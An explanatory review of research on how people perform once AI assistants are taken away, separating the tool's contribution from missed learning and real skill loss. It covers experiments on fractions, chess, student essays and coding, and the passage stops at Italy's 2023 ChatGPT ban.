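# What Happens to People's Skills and Performance When AI Tools Are Taken Away

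## What counts as a withdrawal effect, and how can it be measured?

A withdrawal effect is a change in a person's performance that follows the removal of a tool. Here the tool is an AI assistant, a program, usually running on a large language model, that answers questions or does parts of a task on request. Office workers, programmers, doctors and students routinely use these assistants, and some lose access because a service goes down, a government bans it or an employer cancels the contract. They may then do worse, at least for a while. The word "withdrawal" does not imply addiction. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a mathematical model of how AI use changes workers' capacity to adapt, also uses the word to mean taking the assistance away. Whether heavy users also feel anything like craving is a separate question.

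Some workers have already lost older software after using it for years. Accountants at one IT service firm had relied for more than a decade on a program that did the bookkeeping for fixed assets (equipment and other property that a firm keeps for years) when management discontinued it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what followed. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

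The accountants would have missed the program's help even with their skills intact, so forgetting can't explain all of the firm's trouble. They may also have lost some skill, or have had less than they would have built up over ten years of doing the work by hand. Separating these effects requires a few terms and some subtraction.

### The terms and the arithmetic

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without it. Before chatbots, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* had already separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while people work in partnership with a machine, from effects *of* it, which carry over when they work without the machine.

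Skill loss, or deskilling, is a fall in a person's unaided performance below its earlier level. Missed learning, or never-skilling, is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start, as may happen to a trainee doctor who has always read scans with software. Skill decay is the weakening of a learned skill through lack of practice, whether or not a tool is involved; it can happen to a surgeon on a year's leave. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or a program, to reduce mental work. People do this all the time, often sensibly, and it may or may not weaken their skills.

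Four measurements are enough for the arithmetic. Let *b* be a person's unaided performance before the tool arrives, *a* the performance with the tool, *u* the unaided performance just after removal, and *c* the unaided performance, at that same moment, of comparable people who never had the tool. The drop at removal is *a* − *u*, and it splits in two:

*a* − *u* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *u*)

The first bracket is what the tool was adding: how far the person with the tool outdid comparable people without it. The second is the cost to skill: how far the same person, now alone, falls short of those people. The cost to skill splits again:

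*c* − *u* = (*c* − *b*) + (*b* − *u*)

Here missed learning (*c* − *b*) is how much the others improved over the same period by doing the work themselves. Real loss (*b* − *u*) is how far the person fell below their own starting level.

In a hypothetical example, an insurance clerk settles 10 cases a day before the firm buys an AI assistant, 16 with it, and 9 just after the firm cancels it. Over the same period, clerks at a similar firm that never bought one go from 10 to 11. Of the 7 cases a day lost when the assistant is removed, 5 are the assistant's contribution (16 − 11), 1 is missed learning (11 − 10) and 1 is lost skill (10 − 9). The clerk's manager sees all 7 disappear at once and they look alike, though only 2 of them concern the clerk's ability.

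So a large drop does not by itself prove a loss of skill. A second invented clerk, with *b* = 10, *a* = 18, *u* = 11 and *c* = 11, has the same drop of 7 but no loss of skill. A better assistant also enlarges the drop without changing anyone's ability. If the first clerk's assistant had raised output to 20 cases, with the other three numbers unchanged, the drop would be 11 and the loss of skill would still be 2. Drops at removal should therefore grow as assistants improve, even if users' skills hold steady. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes the gap between a person's assisted and unaided work from the difference between people with different histories of use.

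A disc-game experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) comes close to the second clerk's case. Players with an AI assistant finished the assisted round holding an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, against 21.52 for players without one. In the later rounds, when nobody had an assistant, the researchers found no reliable advantage for either group. The assistant helped a good deal while players had it, and the study did not show that using it reduced their skill. However, a sample of 211 players could miss a small loss. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues would want a formal equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies inside a margin too small to matter, before anyone reported that skill was unaffected.

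The terms can also be negative. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults logic puzzles in three phases: alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could buy hints from a simulated assistant, then alone again. Every group improved. Between the first and last phases, people with no assistant gained an average of 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, and people with cheap hints gained 1.32. Real loss, *b* − *u*, is therefore −1.32, and missed learning, *c* − *b*, is 1.95. The two terms add up to 0.63, the amount by which hint users improved less than people who worked alone. The evidence for this difference is weak (a one-sided test with p below 0.10).

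Missed learning and loss of existing skill probably affect different people. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a model in which doing a task alone raises a skill in proportion to the room left for improvement. Doing the task with AI raises the skill at a much lower rate, and repeated reliance on AI reduces it at a separate rate. Beginners are therefore held back mainly by slower learning, while experts have almost no room to improve, so nearly all the harm to them is loss of existing skill. The model is a hypothesis and doesn't estimate how large either effect is in practice.

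All of this depends on *c*, the hardest of the four numbers to get. It describes people who never had the tool, so it can't be measured by observing users. It also depends on who counts as comparable. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the comparison group can also be people who used AI differently. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), for example, participants who got feedback meant to make them think about their own use of an assistant scored close to a no-AI group on a later unaided test. An employer deciding whether to buy an assistant needs a comparison with people who work without one, while a designer choosing between two versions would rather compare the users of each.

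### What each kind of study can measure

| Design | What it observes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | *b* and *u* | No control group, so *c* is missing |
| Randomised removal | *a*, *u* and *c*; also *b* if there is a pretest | Unequal dropout; testing too soon |
| Natural experiment (a ban or an outage) | *a* and *u* | *c* is often missing; people find substitutes |
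| Heavy users against light users | *u* at different levels of use | Self-selection |
| Interviews and case studies | None of the four as a number | People do not notice their own lost skill |

A before-and-after study tests the same people before they get the tool and again without it. The best-known example concerns Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a flexible probe. Scientific American reports that they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies during the three months before they got an AI system, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it during the three months after. The difference, *b* − *u*, is six percentage points. We don't know how doctors without the system would have done over the same months, and a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

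When people are still learning, *c* rises and a before-and-after comparison understates the harm to skill. In the puzzle experiment, the 75 people who never asked for a hint went from 2.03 correct objects per minute to 3.86. A hint user whose rate stayed the same would have fallen far behind them, but the comparison would have shown no loss. When conditions get worse for everyone, *c* falls and the comparison overstates the harm.

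Comparisons of assisted and unaided work can also mislead if the tasks differ. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reanalysed records of 181 university students and found that they scored substantially higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, and Fan did not attribute the gap to AI.

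Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the missing *c*. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with an assistant, then take it away and give everyone the same unaided test. The difference between the groups' scores estimates *c* − *u*. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used this design with fraction problems. People worked through 12 problems, with or without a chatbot in a sidebar, and then did three more alone. On those three, the group that had lost the chatbot solved 57% and the control group solved 74%.

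Some of that 17-point gap came from unequal exclusions. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with a chatbot could meet that threshold by copying answers. This removed 6 of 191 people from the chatbot group and 43 of 163 from the control group, so the control group lost its weakest members while many weak members stayed in the chatbot group. The researchers noted this problem and ran a second experiment that used a short pretest to decide who stayed in. Exclusion rates were then nearly equal (11.7% and 12.9%), and the gap shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%. The pretest may not explain all of that reduction, because other things also changed between the experiments, including that the control group now had a sidebar that was taken away.

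These tests also came minutes after a 10-to-15-minute session. In the first experiment, the chatbot was removed without warning, so surprise or annoyance may have affected scores along with any missing skill. Fan argues for delayed tests that include unfamiliar problems. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show that a gap can narrow over time because the former users recover or because the comparison group gets worse, so researchers need to follow both groups to know which happened.

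Nobody can randomly assign people to use an assistant for ten years. A firm could take the assistant away from a random half of its long-time users, which would measure the drop, *a* − *u*, very well. But *c* would still be unknown, because those people were not randomly assigned to use the assistant in the first place.

Natural experiments have the same limit. A ban or an outage removes a tool from people who have used it for months in their real jobs. Researchers usually analyse such events by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one, so that a holiday or a slow market that hits both groups cancels out. But the unaffected group often consists of people who still have the tool. The estimate then captures the whole drop in performance, without separating the loss of the tool's help from any loss of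 skill. To separate them, researchers also need people of similar ability who never used the tool.

Removal is seldom clean outside the laboratory, either. On March 3, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon and its contractors to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, within six months. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one official says staff now query large datasets by hand in Excel. Others were delaying the switch, and contractors were considering rival models. A before-and-after study of the whole department would mix people with no assistant, people with a different one and people who still had Claude, so it would probably understate the drop in performance.

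Comparing heavy users with light users is easy, since surveys and usage logs already exist, but people choose how much they use a tool, and that choice can distort the results. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 37 people in the chatbot group who reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group, which had no chatbot. Since neither used a chatbot, the non-users were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although an easy pretest had shown no significant difference. People who used the chatbot mainly to get answers solved 65%, which is 24 points below the non-users. But if the chatbot did not lower the scores of those who ignored it or only asked for hints, the 6-point gap between the randomly assigned groups would imply that it lowered answer-seekers' scores by about 10 points, since they made up 61% of the chatbot group.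 Liu and colleagues caution that their comparisons by type of use are not necessarily causal.

Larger samples would not fix this, but they would help detect small effects. Fan expects ordinary use to have a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation) of only 0.1 to 0.2, and concludes that studies need thousands of participants. None of the studies Fan reviewed linked individuals' use of a general-purpose assistant to their own later unaided results at any meaningful scale.

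Interviews and case studies, like the one of the accountants, can cover settings where nobody ran a test. They can establish which tasks people had forgotten and how a firm coped. They are poor at detecting a loss of skill before the tool is taken away, because people may not know they have lost it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, concluded that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge the erosion while the automation is running. Self-ratings were also misleading in the disc game. After the unaided round, players who had earlier had the assistant rated their own success significantly higher than the other players rated theirs, but they had not performed reliably better.

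## Do people do worse after a chatbot is taken away than if they had never had it?

They often do, but usually by a modest margin, and much depends on how they used the chatbot. People who let it supply the answers tend to do worse alone afterwards than people who practised without it. People who used it for hints or explanations mostly do about as well, and in one experiment from July 2026, students who were free to use AI did better than students who were not. The difference, *c* − *u*, is how much worse former users do than similar people who worked alone throughout. Most experiments that estimate it last less than an hour.

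### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 participants, all in the United States. Two used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. In each, one group worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of a 10-to-15-minute session, then lost it for the last three problems. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the model every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants knew that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but the sidebar disappeared without warning.

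In the first experiment, which had the largest gap, former chatbot users solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74% (*d* = −0.45), though the uneven exclusions account for part of the difference. In the second experiment, which had an unaided pretest, the gap was 6 points (71% against 77%, *d* = −0.20), or about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The gap remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems (143 with the chatbot and 140 without), with former users solving 78% of the final problems and the control group 85%. People probably do slightly worse on fractions after losing the chatbot than if they had never had it.

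The reading experiment found a larger difference. Its 201 participants answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, taken from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three on their own. On those three, former GPT-5 users got 76% right, compared with 89% for the control group (*d* = −0.42). This was the smallest of the three experiments, and its pretest was a single question. The plausible range for *d* is −0.73 to −0.11, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

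About half of each gap comes from people giving up on problems rather than getting them wrong. Participants could skip any problem. In the first experiment, former chatbot users skipped 20% of the last three problems and got 23% wrong, while the control group skipped 11% and got 15% wrong, so skipping accounts for 9 points of the 17-point gap. In the second experiment, it accounts for 3 of the 6 points, though the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not statistically significant. In reading, it accounts for 7 of the 13 points (8% against 1%).

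Participants knew they would be paid the same whatever their score, so they lost nothing by skipping questions. An accountant whose AI assistant goes down in the last week of tax season can't skip the return, so the half of the gap that came from skipping may shrink in paid work. That reasoning doesn't apply to the other half, which came from wrong answers.

The chatbot group's shortfall seems to come from missed practice and a reduced willingness to keep trying, whatever caused the latter. People don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, but the control group had just had practice that directly helped on the final test. One of the test's three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice set. People in the control group had worked it out, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many in the chatbot group had presumably pasted in an answer.

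### Students and delayed tests

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the gap would last until the next day. Experiments with students can be more informative here, because the unaided test often comes later and covers material the students were supposed to learn.

The best-known study of this question is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025. About 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils practised maths. Some used GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 that would solve the problems for them, some used a more restricted AI tutor, and others had no AI. Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better during practice than those without AI, then 17% worse in an exam taken without AI.

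That 17% is a proportion of the control group's score, so it is not equivalent to the 17 points in the first fraction experiment. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the pupils' deficit at 0.19 standard deviations. This almost matches the corrected fraction result, even though the pupils were tested on new material and the adults in the fraction experiment were tested on arithmetic they had learned long ago.

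Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, waited much longer before testing. He randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*, the ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85. Surprise or annoyance at losing the chatbot can't explain a gap that appears after six weeks.

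By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been given access to AI did better without it than students who had not. They gave each of 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, a technical topic that few knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Working in supervised computer rooms, the students had up to 35 minutes to read about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not. Then everyone took a short test alone. Students who had written without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had been given access scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, again without AI, the lead was 5.1 points. The essays that former AI users wrote alone in that second session were also better in style and more relevant to the question.

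Students from the AI rooms cheated more often on the first test, at a rate 12.6 percentage points above the 4.9% in the other rooms. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of the first gain. It doesn't easily explain the gain a week later.

The more important complication is that the two groups in this experiment spent the same time studying, about 33 minutes, because the room offered them little else to do. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not show what happens then. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent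 on maths problems and what they learned from them. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so other changes over those years could have contributed.

Some experiments, including the disc game, detected no difference in either direction. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (October 2026), researchers gave randomly chosen students early access to two AI interfaces while they were learning to write mathematical proofs. Those students got higher marks on homework, but the researchers detected no advantage for them in the next exam, which they sat without AI. Later, when every student had access, those who sent the chatbot more messages did worse in the following exam. They had already been less confident, so sending more messages may have been a result of their difficulties as much as a cause.

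Contractor and Reyes also pooled estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This average doesn't show the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because several of the gains come from purpose-built tutors or teacher-led lessons. The losses often come from tools that could do the practice for the learner, including GPT Base.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

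If that explanation is right, how people use a chatbot should matter more than whether they have one. In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the chatbot group how they had used it. The 82 who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76% of the final problems on their own, about the same as the control group's 77%, and skipped 5%. The 189 who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Compared with their own pretest scores, the people who asked for answers did 11 points worse, while those who asked for hints or clarification did 5 points better.

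However, the participants chose whether to ask for hints or answers. Someone who asks for a hint when the answer is available is probably more diligent or more interested than someone who takes the answer, and would probably have done better even without a chatbot. Finding out whether hints are safer requires assigning the kind of help at random.

Bastani and colleagues did so with their restricted version, GPT Tutor. It also used GPT-4 but gave pupils teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Liu and colleagues describe the harm as partly reduced in this group. Pupils did not choose their version, so their diligence can't explain the difference. But GPT Tutor both withheld solutions and added teachers' knowledge of where pupils go wrong, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

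A 12-week chess course better isolated the effect of giving students the answers. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 chess club members and gave them all the same training app, with games against an engine set to their level. The app alerted every student when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move, according to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. A randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move on demand. After 12 weeks, the students without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

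Part of that gap arose because students with the button completed 24% fewer training games. Many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the 64% gain to about 49%. These students gained only 30%, so they probably learned less from each game as well. The harm came from requests for help on problems that were hard but within the student's reach, while requests on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Strong players did not lose less than beginners, but students who had been putting more hours into chess before the study did.

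These students knew they were relying on the button too much, but their use still rose from about 5 presses per game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth. Someone who uses a chatbot at work can get similar help all day. But every student in the course had some AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with none.

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, each request for help revealed the correct position of one of six objects and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, depending on the player's group. Players with the larger deduction improved by 1.66 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for those with no assistant and 1.32 for those with the smaller deduction. This order is what one would expect if help displaces learning, though the statistical evidence is thin. By subtraction, 33 of the 82 players who could ask for help never did, which dilutes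 any effect.

In the last phase, the groups placed equally many objects correctly, but people who had had easy access to an assistant took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no assistant. They had not become as quick at the task.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether improvement was related to how many times people asked for help, or to how much of their time they spent thinking alone before the first request. Only time spent thinking alone predicted improvement, and only modestly. Each additional minute of it in a 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Again, people chose how long to think, so the relation may not be causal.

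Contractor and Reyes found more reassuring results for students who let AI do the work. They used a language model to sort their students' chat logs. In 49% of cases the student had worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and in 32% the student had mainly had it do the writing. A week later, the students who had worked with the AI were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of students who had had no AI, and those who had delegated the writing were 0.19 ahead, though neither lead was statistically significant. The delegating students' essays had been much better than average while they had AI, but were neither better nor worse than the control group's once they wrote alone. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, delegation was associated with a deficit.

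The difference may come from what the tests required. A student who pastes in a chatbot's essay on carbon capture has probably read some of it, which is enough to answer some factual questions later, but a student who copies the chatbot's answer of 11/20 to a fractions problem has learned nothing about how to add fractions. I expect delegation to do more harm when the skill is a procedure that people learn by carrying it out.

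In the disc game, players who thought aloud to the assistant on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than players who had never had it. In the same study, people's performance with the assistant correlated negatively (−0.31) with their later unaided performance, so good assisted work is a poor guide to who will do well without it. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' puzzles, forecasts from the assisted phase overestimated how well AI users would later do alone.

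### Use over days, weeks and months

Three studies followed people for longer, though none of them involved daily work with an assistant over months.

The oldest study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), examined creativity in 61 Chinese college students. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days. On the five days between, half of them had ChatGPT for two daily tasks: listing unusual uses for an everyday object and proposing new features for a product. Raters who did not know who had used ChatGPT scored the answers.

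On the sixth day, the last with ChatGPT, its users scored 39.8 for the novelty of their ideas and the control group scored 14.8. The next day, without ChatGPT, the former users scored 17.6 and the control group 13.0. The former users' score fell by more than half, but not below that of people who had never had ChatGPT. In a follow-up on the thirtieth day, when everyone listed uses for a sponge, the former users again did no worse than the control group. One of the paper's tables shows them with a significant lead in novelty that day, although the text reports no difference.

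With about 30 people in each group, an experiment like this can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it would have missed a deficit as small as the one in fractions. Still, these results show that the drop alone can be misleading. A manager who saw output halve overnight might well conclude that the staff had lost the ability to think for themselves.

ChatGPT did seem to have a lasting effect on how alike the students' answers were. The researchers used a language model to measure similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the same meaning. On the first day, the two groups' answers were about equally alike (0.35 and 0.36). On the thirtieth, the former ChatGPT users' answers were more alike (0.39) than the control group's (0.33). This result comes from one task about a sponge, and Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence in their students'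 essays, either while the students used AI or a week later.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran a month-long study of fake news. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

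With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 points. Unaided accuracy, tested at the end of each session, fell over the month and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The decline came almost entirely from people taking fake items for real. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, MIT's own account by Conner-Simons, describes this as a decline from before the study started. That is not quite right, because the week-0 figure also comes from the end of a session, after participants had used the chatbot.

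Each session also began with an unaided test, which is the better measure of lasting skill because participants had not yet used the chatbot that day. Scores on this test fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no real decline. Rani and colleagues accept that part of the steeper decline in end-of-session scores could come from fatigue or a brief dependence that wears off between sessions.

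The study's greatest weakness is that it had no group that judged fake news for a month without the chatbot, so *c* is missing. Boredom with the task would produce the same decline in week 4, as would a harder set of items that week by chance. The study does show that a month of persuasive correction did not teach people to spot fakes, though about a quarter of them felt they were improving.

Rani and colleagues also examined which features of the conversations were correlated with better unaided judgment. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions did better in the tests at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately did worse (−0.31). This agrees with the chess and GPT Tutor results, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few correlations would appear by chance, and because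 a chatbot may ask more questions of people who already reason well.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, is the study with the longest span and the most contested. Its 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). Eighteen used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. In a fourth session, at the end of about four months, 18 of them returned and switched conditions. Those who had used the chatbot wrote without it, and those who had written without a tool used the chatbot.

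Kosmyna and colleagues reported that chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the poorest recall of their own essays, and that these effects had not fully disappeared when they wrote without the chatbot. They called this the accumulation of "cognitive debt". Other researchers soon restated the finding. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), for instance, describes the former chatbot users as underperforming even after the tool was taken away.

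Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise objections serious enough to disregard the fourth session's results. By a standard calculation, the design needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and the fourth session had 18. Kosmyna and colleagues also contradict themselves about how accurately people quoted their essays in that session, which was one of the main behavioural measures of the supposed debt. In the results section, former chatbot users quoted more accurately than the people who had just received the chatbot, but in the discussion section they quoted less accurately.

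The brain measurements are hard to interpret too. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily mean a group had less brain activity. They ran up to 1,000 statistical tests and did not explain clearly how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. Stanković and colleagues also point out that search-engine users recalled their essays as well as people with no tool, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any delegation builds up debt.

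The study had no proper comparison group for the former chatbot users, because nobody wrote a fourth essay alone after writing three alone. The fourth session also reused earlier essay topics, and familiarity with a topic can itself change both brain activity and recall. Even a perfect analysis of the data therefore couldn't show whether people do worse after losing a chatbot than if they had never had one.

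### Lost skill or missed learning?

The table sets the studies side by side. "Shortfall" means that former users did worse than the comparison group in an unaided test.

| Study | People | Time with AI | Unaided test | Result | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 1 | 354 | about 10 min | At once | 57% against 74% solved; inflated by exclusions | Missed practice, giving up |
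| Liu and colleagues, fractions 2 | 667 | about 10 min | At once | 71% against 77% solved | Missed practice, giving up |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 201 | about 10 min | At once | 76% against 89% correct | Missed practice, giving up |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 | 20 min | At once | Gain of 1.32 against 1.95 objects per minute | Missed learning |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 min | At once; 1 week | 6.7, then 5.1 points ahead | Extra learning |
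| Barcaui | 120 | One assignment | 45 days | 5.75 against 6.85 out of 10 | Missed learning |
| Bastani and colleagues | about 1,000 | School practice | Later exam | 17% shortfall with GPT Base; smaller with GPT Tutor | Missed learning |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Students learning proofs | Homework | Next exam | No advantage detected | None detected |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 61 | 5 days | Next day; day 30 | No shortfall | None detected |
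| Rani and colleagues | 67 | 3 sessions in 4 weeks | Start and end of each session | 6.8 points down at the start (not significant), 15.3 at the end | Unclear; no comparison group |
| Chess course | 200+ | 12 weeks | After the course | Gain of 30% against 64%; both groups had AI | Missed learning |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54, then 18 | 3 sessions | Fourth session | Disputed | Unclear; no comparison group |

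None of these studies establishes a real loss, meaning that people's unaided performance fell below its earlier level while a comparison group's did not. The chess students and the puzzle players all improved, but the heavier AI users improved less. Barcaui's undergraduates and the Turkish pupils were learning new material, so they probably learned less of it. The same is probably true of the software engineers in a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who did worse on a quiz after learning an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant.

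Two results come closer to showing a real loss. In the second fraction experiment, answer-seekers' scores fell 11 points, but the pretest had one-step problems and two of the three final problems were harder, so the scores are not on the same scale. The other result, a 6.8-point decline in spotting fake news, may be due to chance.

Chatbots may still erode established skills. People lose an established skill by not using it for a long time, and no experiment here kept anyone from practising for long. Students in the chess course still played official games without the button, and the fraction solvers went only ten minutes without doing arithmetic. The chess course and the essay study spread AI use over months, but the first compared two kinds of AI help and the second had only a few essay-writing sessions. None of these experiments tested what happens to someone who has delegated part of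 a job every working day for a year.

The comparison groups also weren't made up of people who had never had a chatbot. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI when Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment, and their control group went without it for 35 minutes.

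## What have studies of coding assistants found?

Programmers took up AI assistants early, and much of their work leaves a dated public record, so researchers can study both what people learn with an assistant and what happens to their output when they lose it. People who learn a new programming tool with an assistant tend to understand the tool less well afterwards than people who learn without one. People who lose an assistant seem to produce somewhat less for a while, though findings differ on how much output falls and, for beginners, on whether it falls or rises. None of these studies shows that experienced programmers have become worse at programming.

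### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a ready-made collection of code that other programs can use) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs: a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could read their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

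The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The effect is fairly large (*d* = 0.74), but its exact size is a little uncertain because Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15%. People with the assistant took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

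The groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask why code fails, and least on questions that ask what code does. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met along the way. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer starts a background job and never waits for its result, and a person who has to clear that warning alone learns how Trio runs such jobs. This explanation is plausible, but it is less certain than the overall gap because Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison by question type in advance.

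They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
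| Had it write everything and pasted in the result | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. As in the fraction experiments, almost all of the shortfall came from people who let the assistant do the thinking. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

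However, these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. The four who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the worst on the quiz, but they may have asked for so many fixes because they were struggling from the start.

The quiz measured missed learning, *c* − *b*. None of the participants had used Trio before, so *b* was close to zero and they had no knowledge of it to lose. Shen and Tamkin did not test participants' general Python skills after the session or retest them on Trio later.

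Experienced programmers also learned less with AI. People without it scored higher at every level of experience, including among those with seven or more years of coding. This matters because even experienced programmers often have to learn new libraries.

Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, which write and run code with little supervision, but expect them to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user. Developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One felt sure they would never become as good as someone who had grown up without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group also rated its learning lower than the other group did, and some of its members called themselves lazy.

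### Italy bans ChatGPT for four weeks

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and its maker, OpenAI, cut off users in Italy until April 28. Many programmers publish their work on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every public action. Researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare developers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries. Two teams did this in three papers, and the results conflict.

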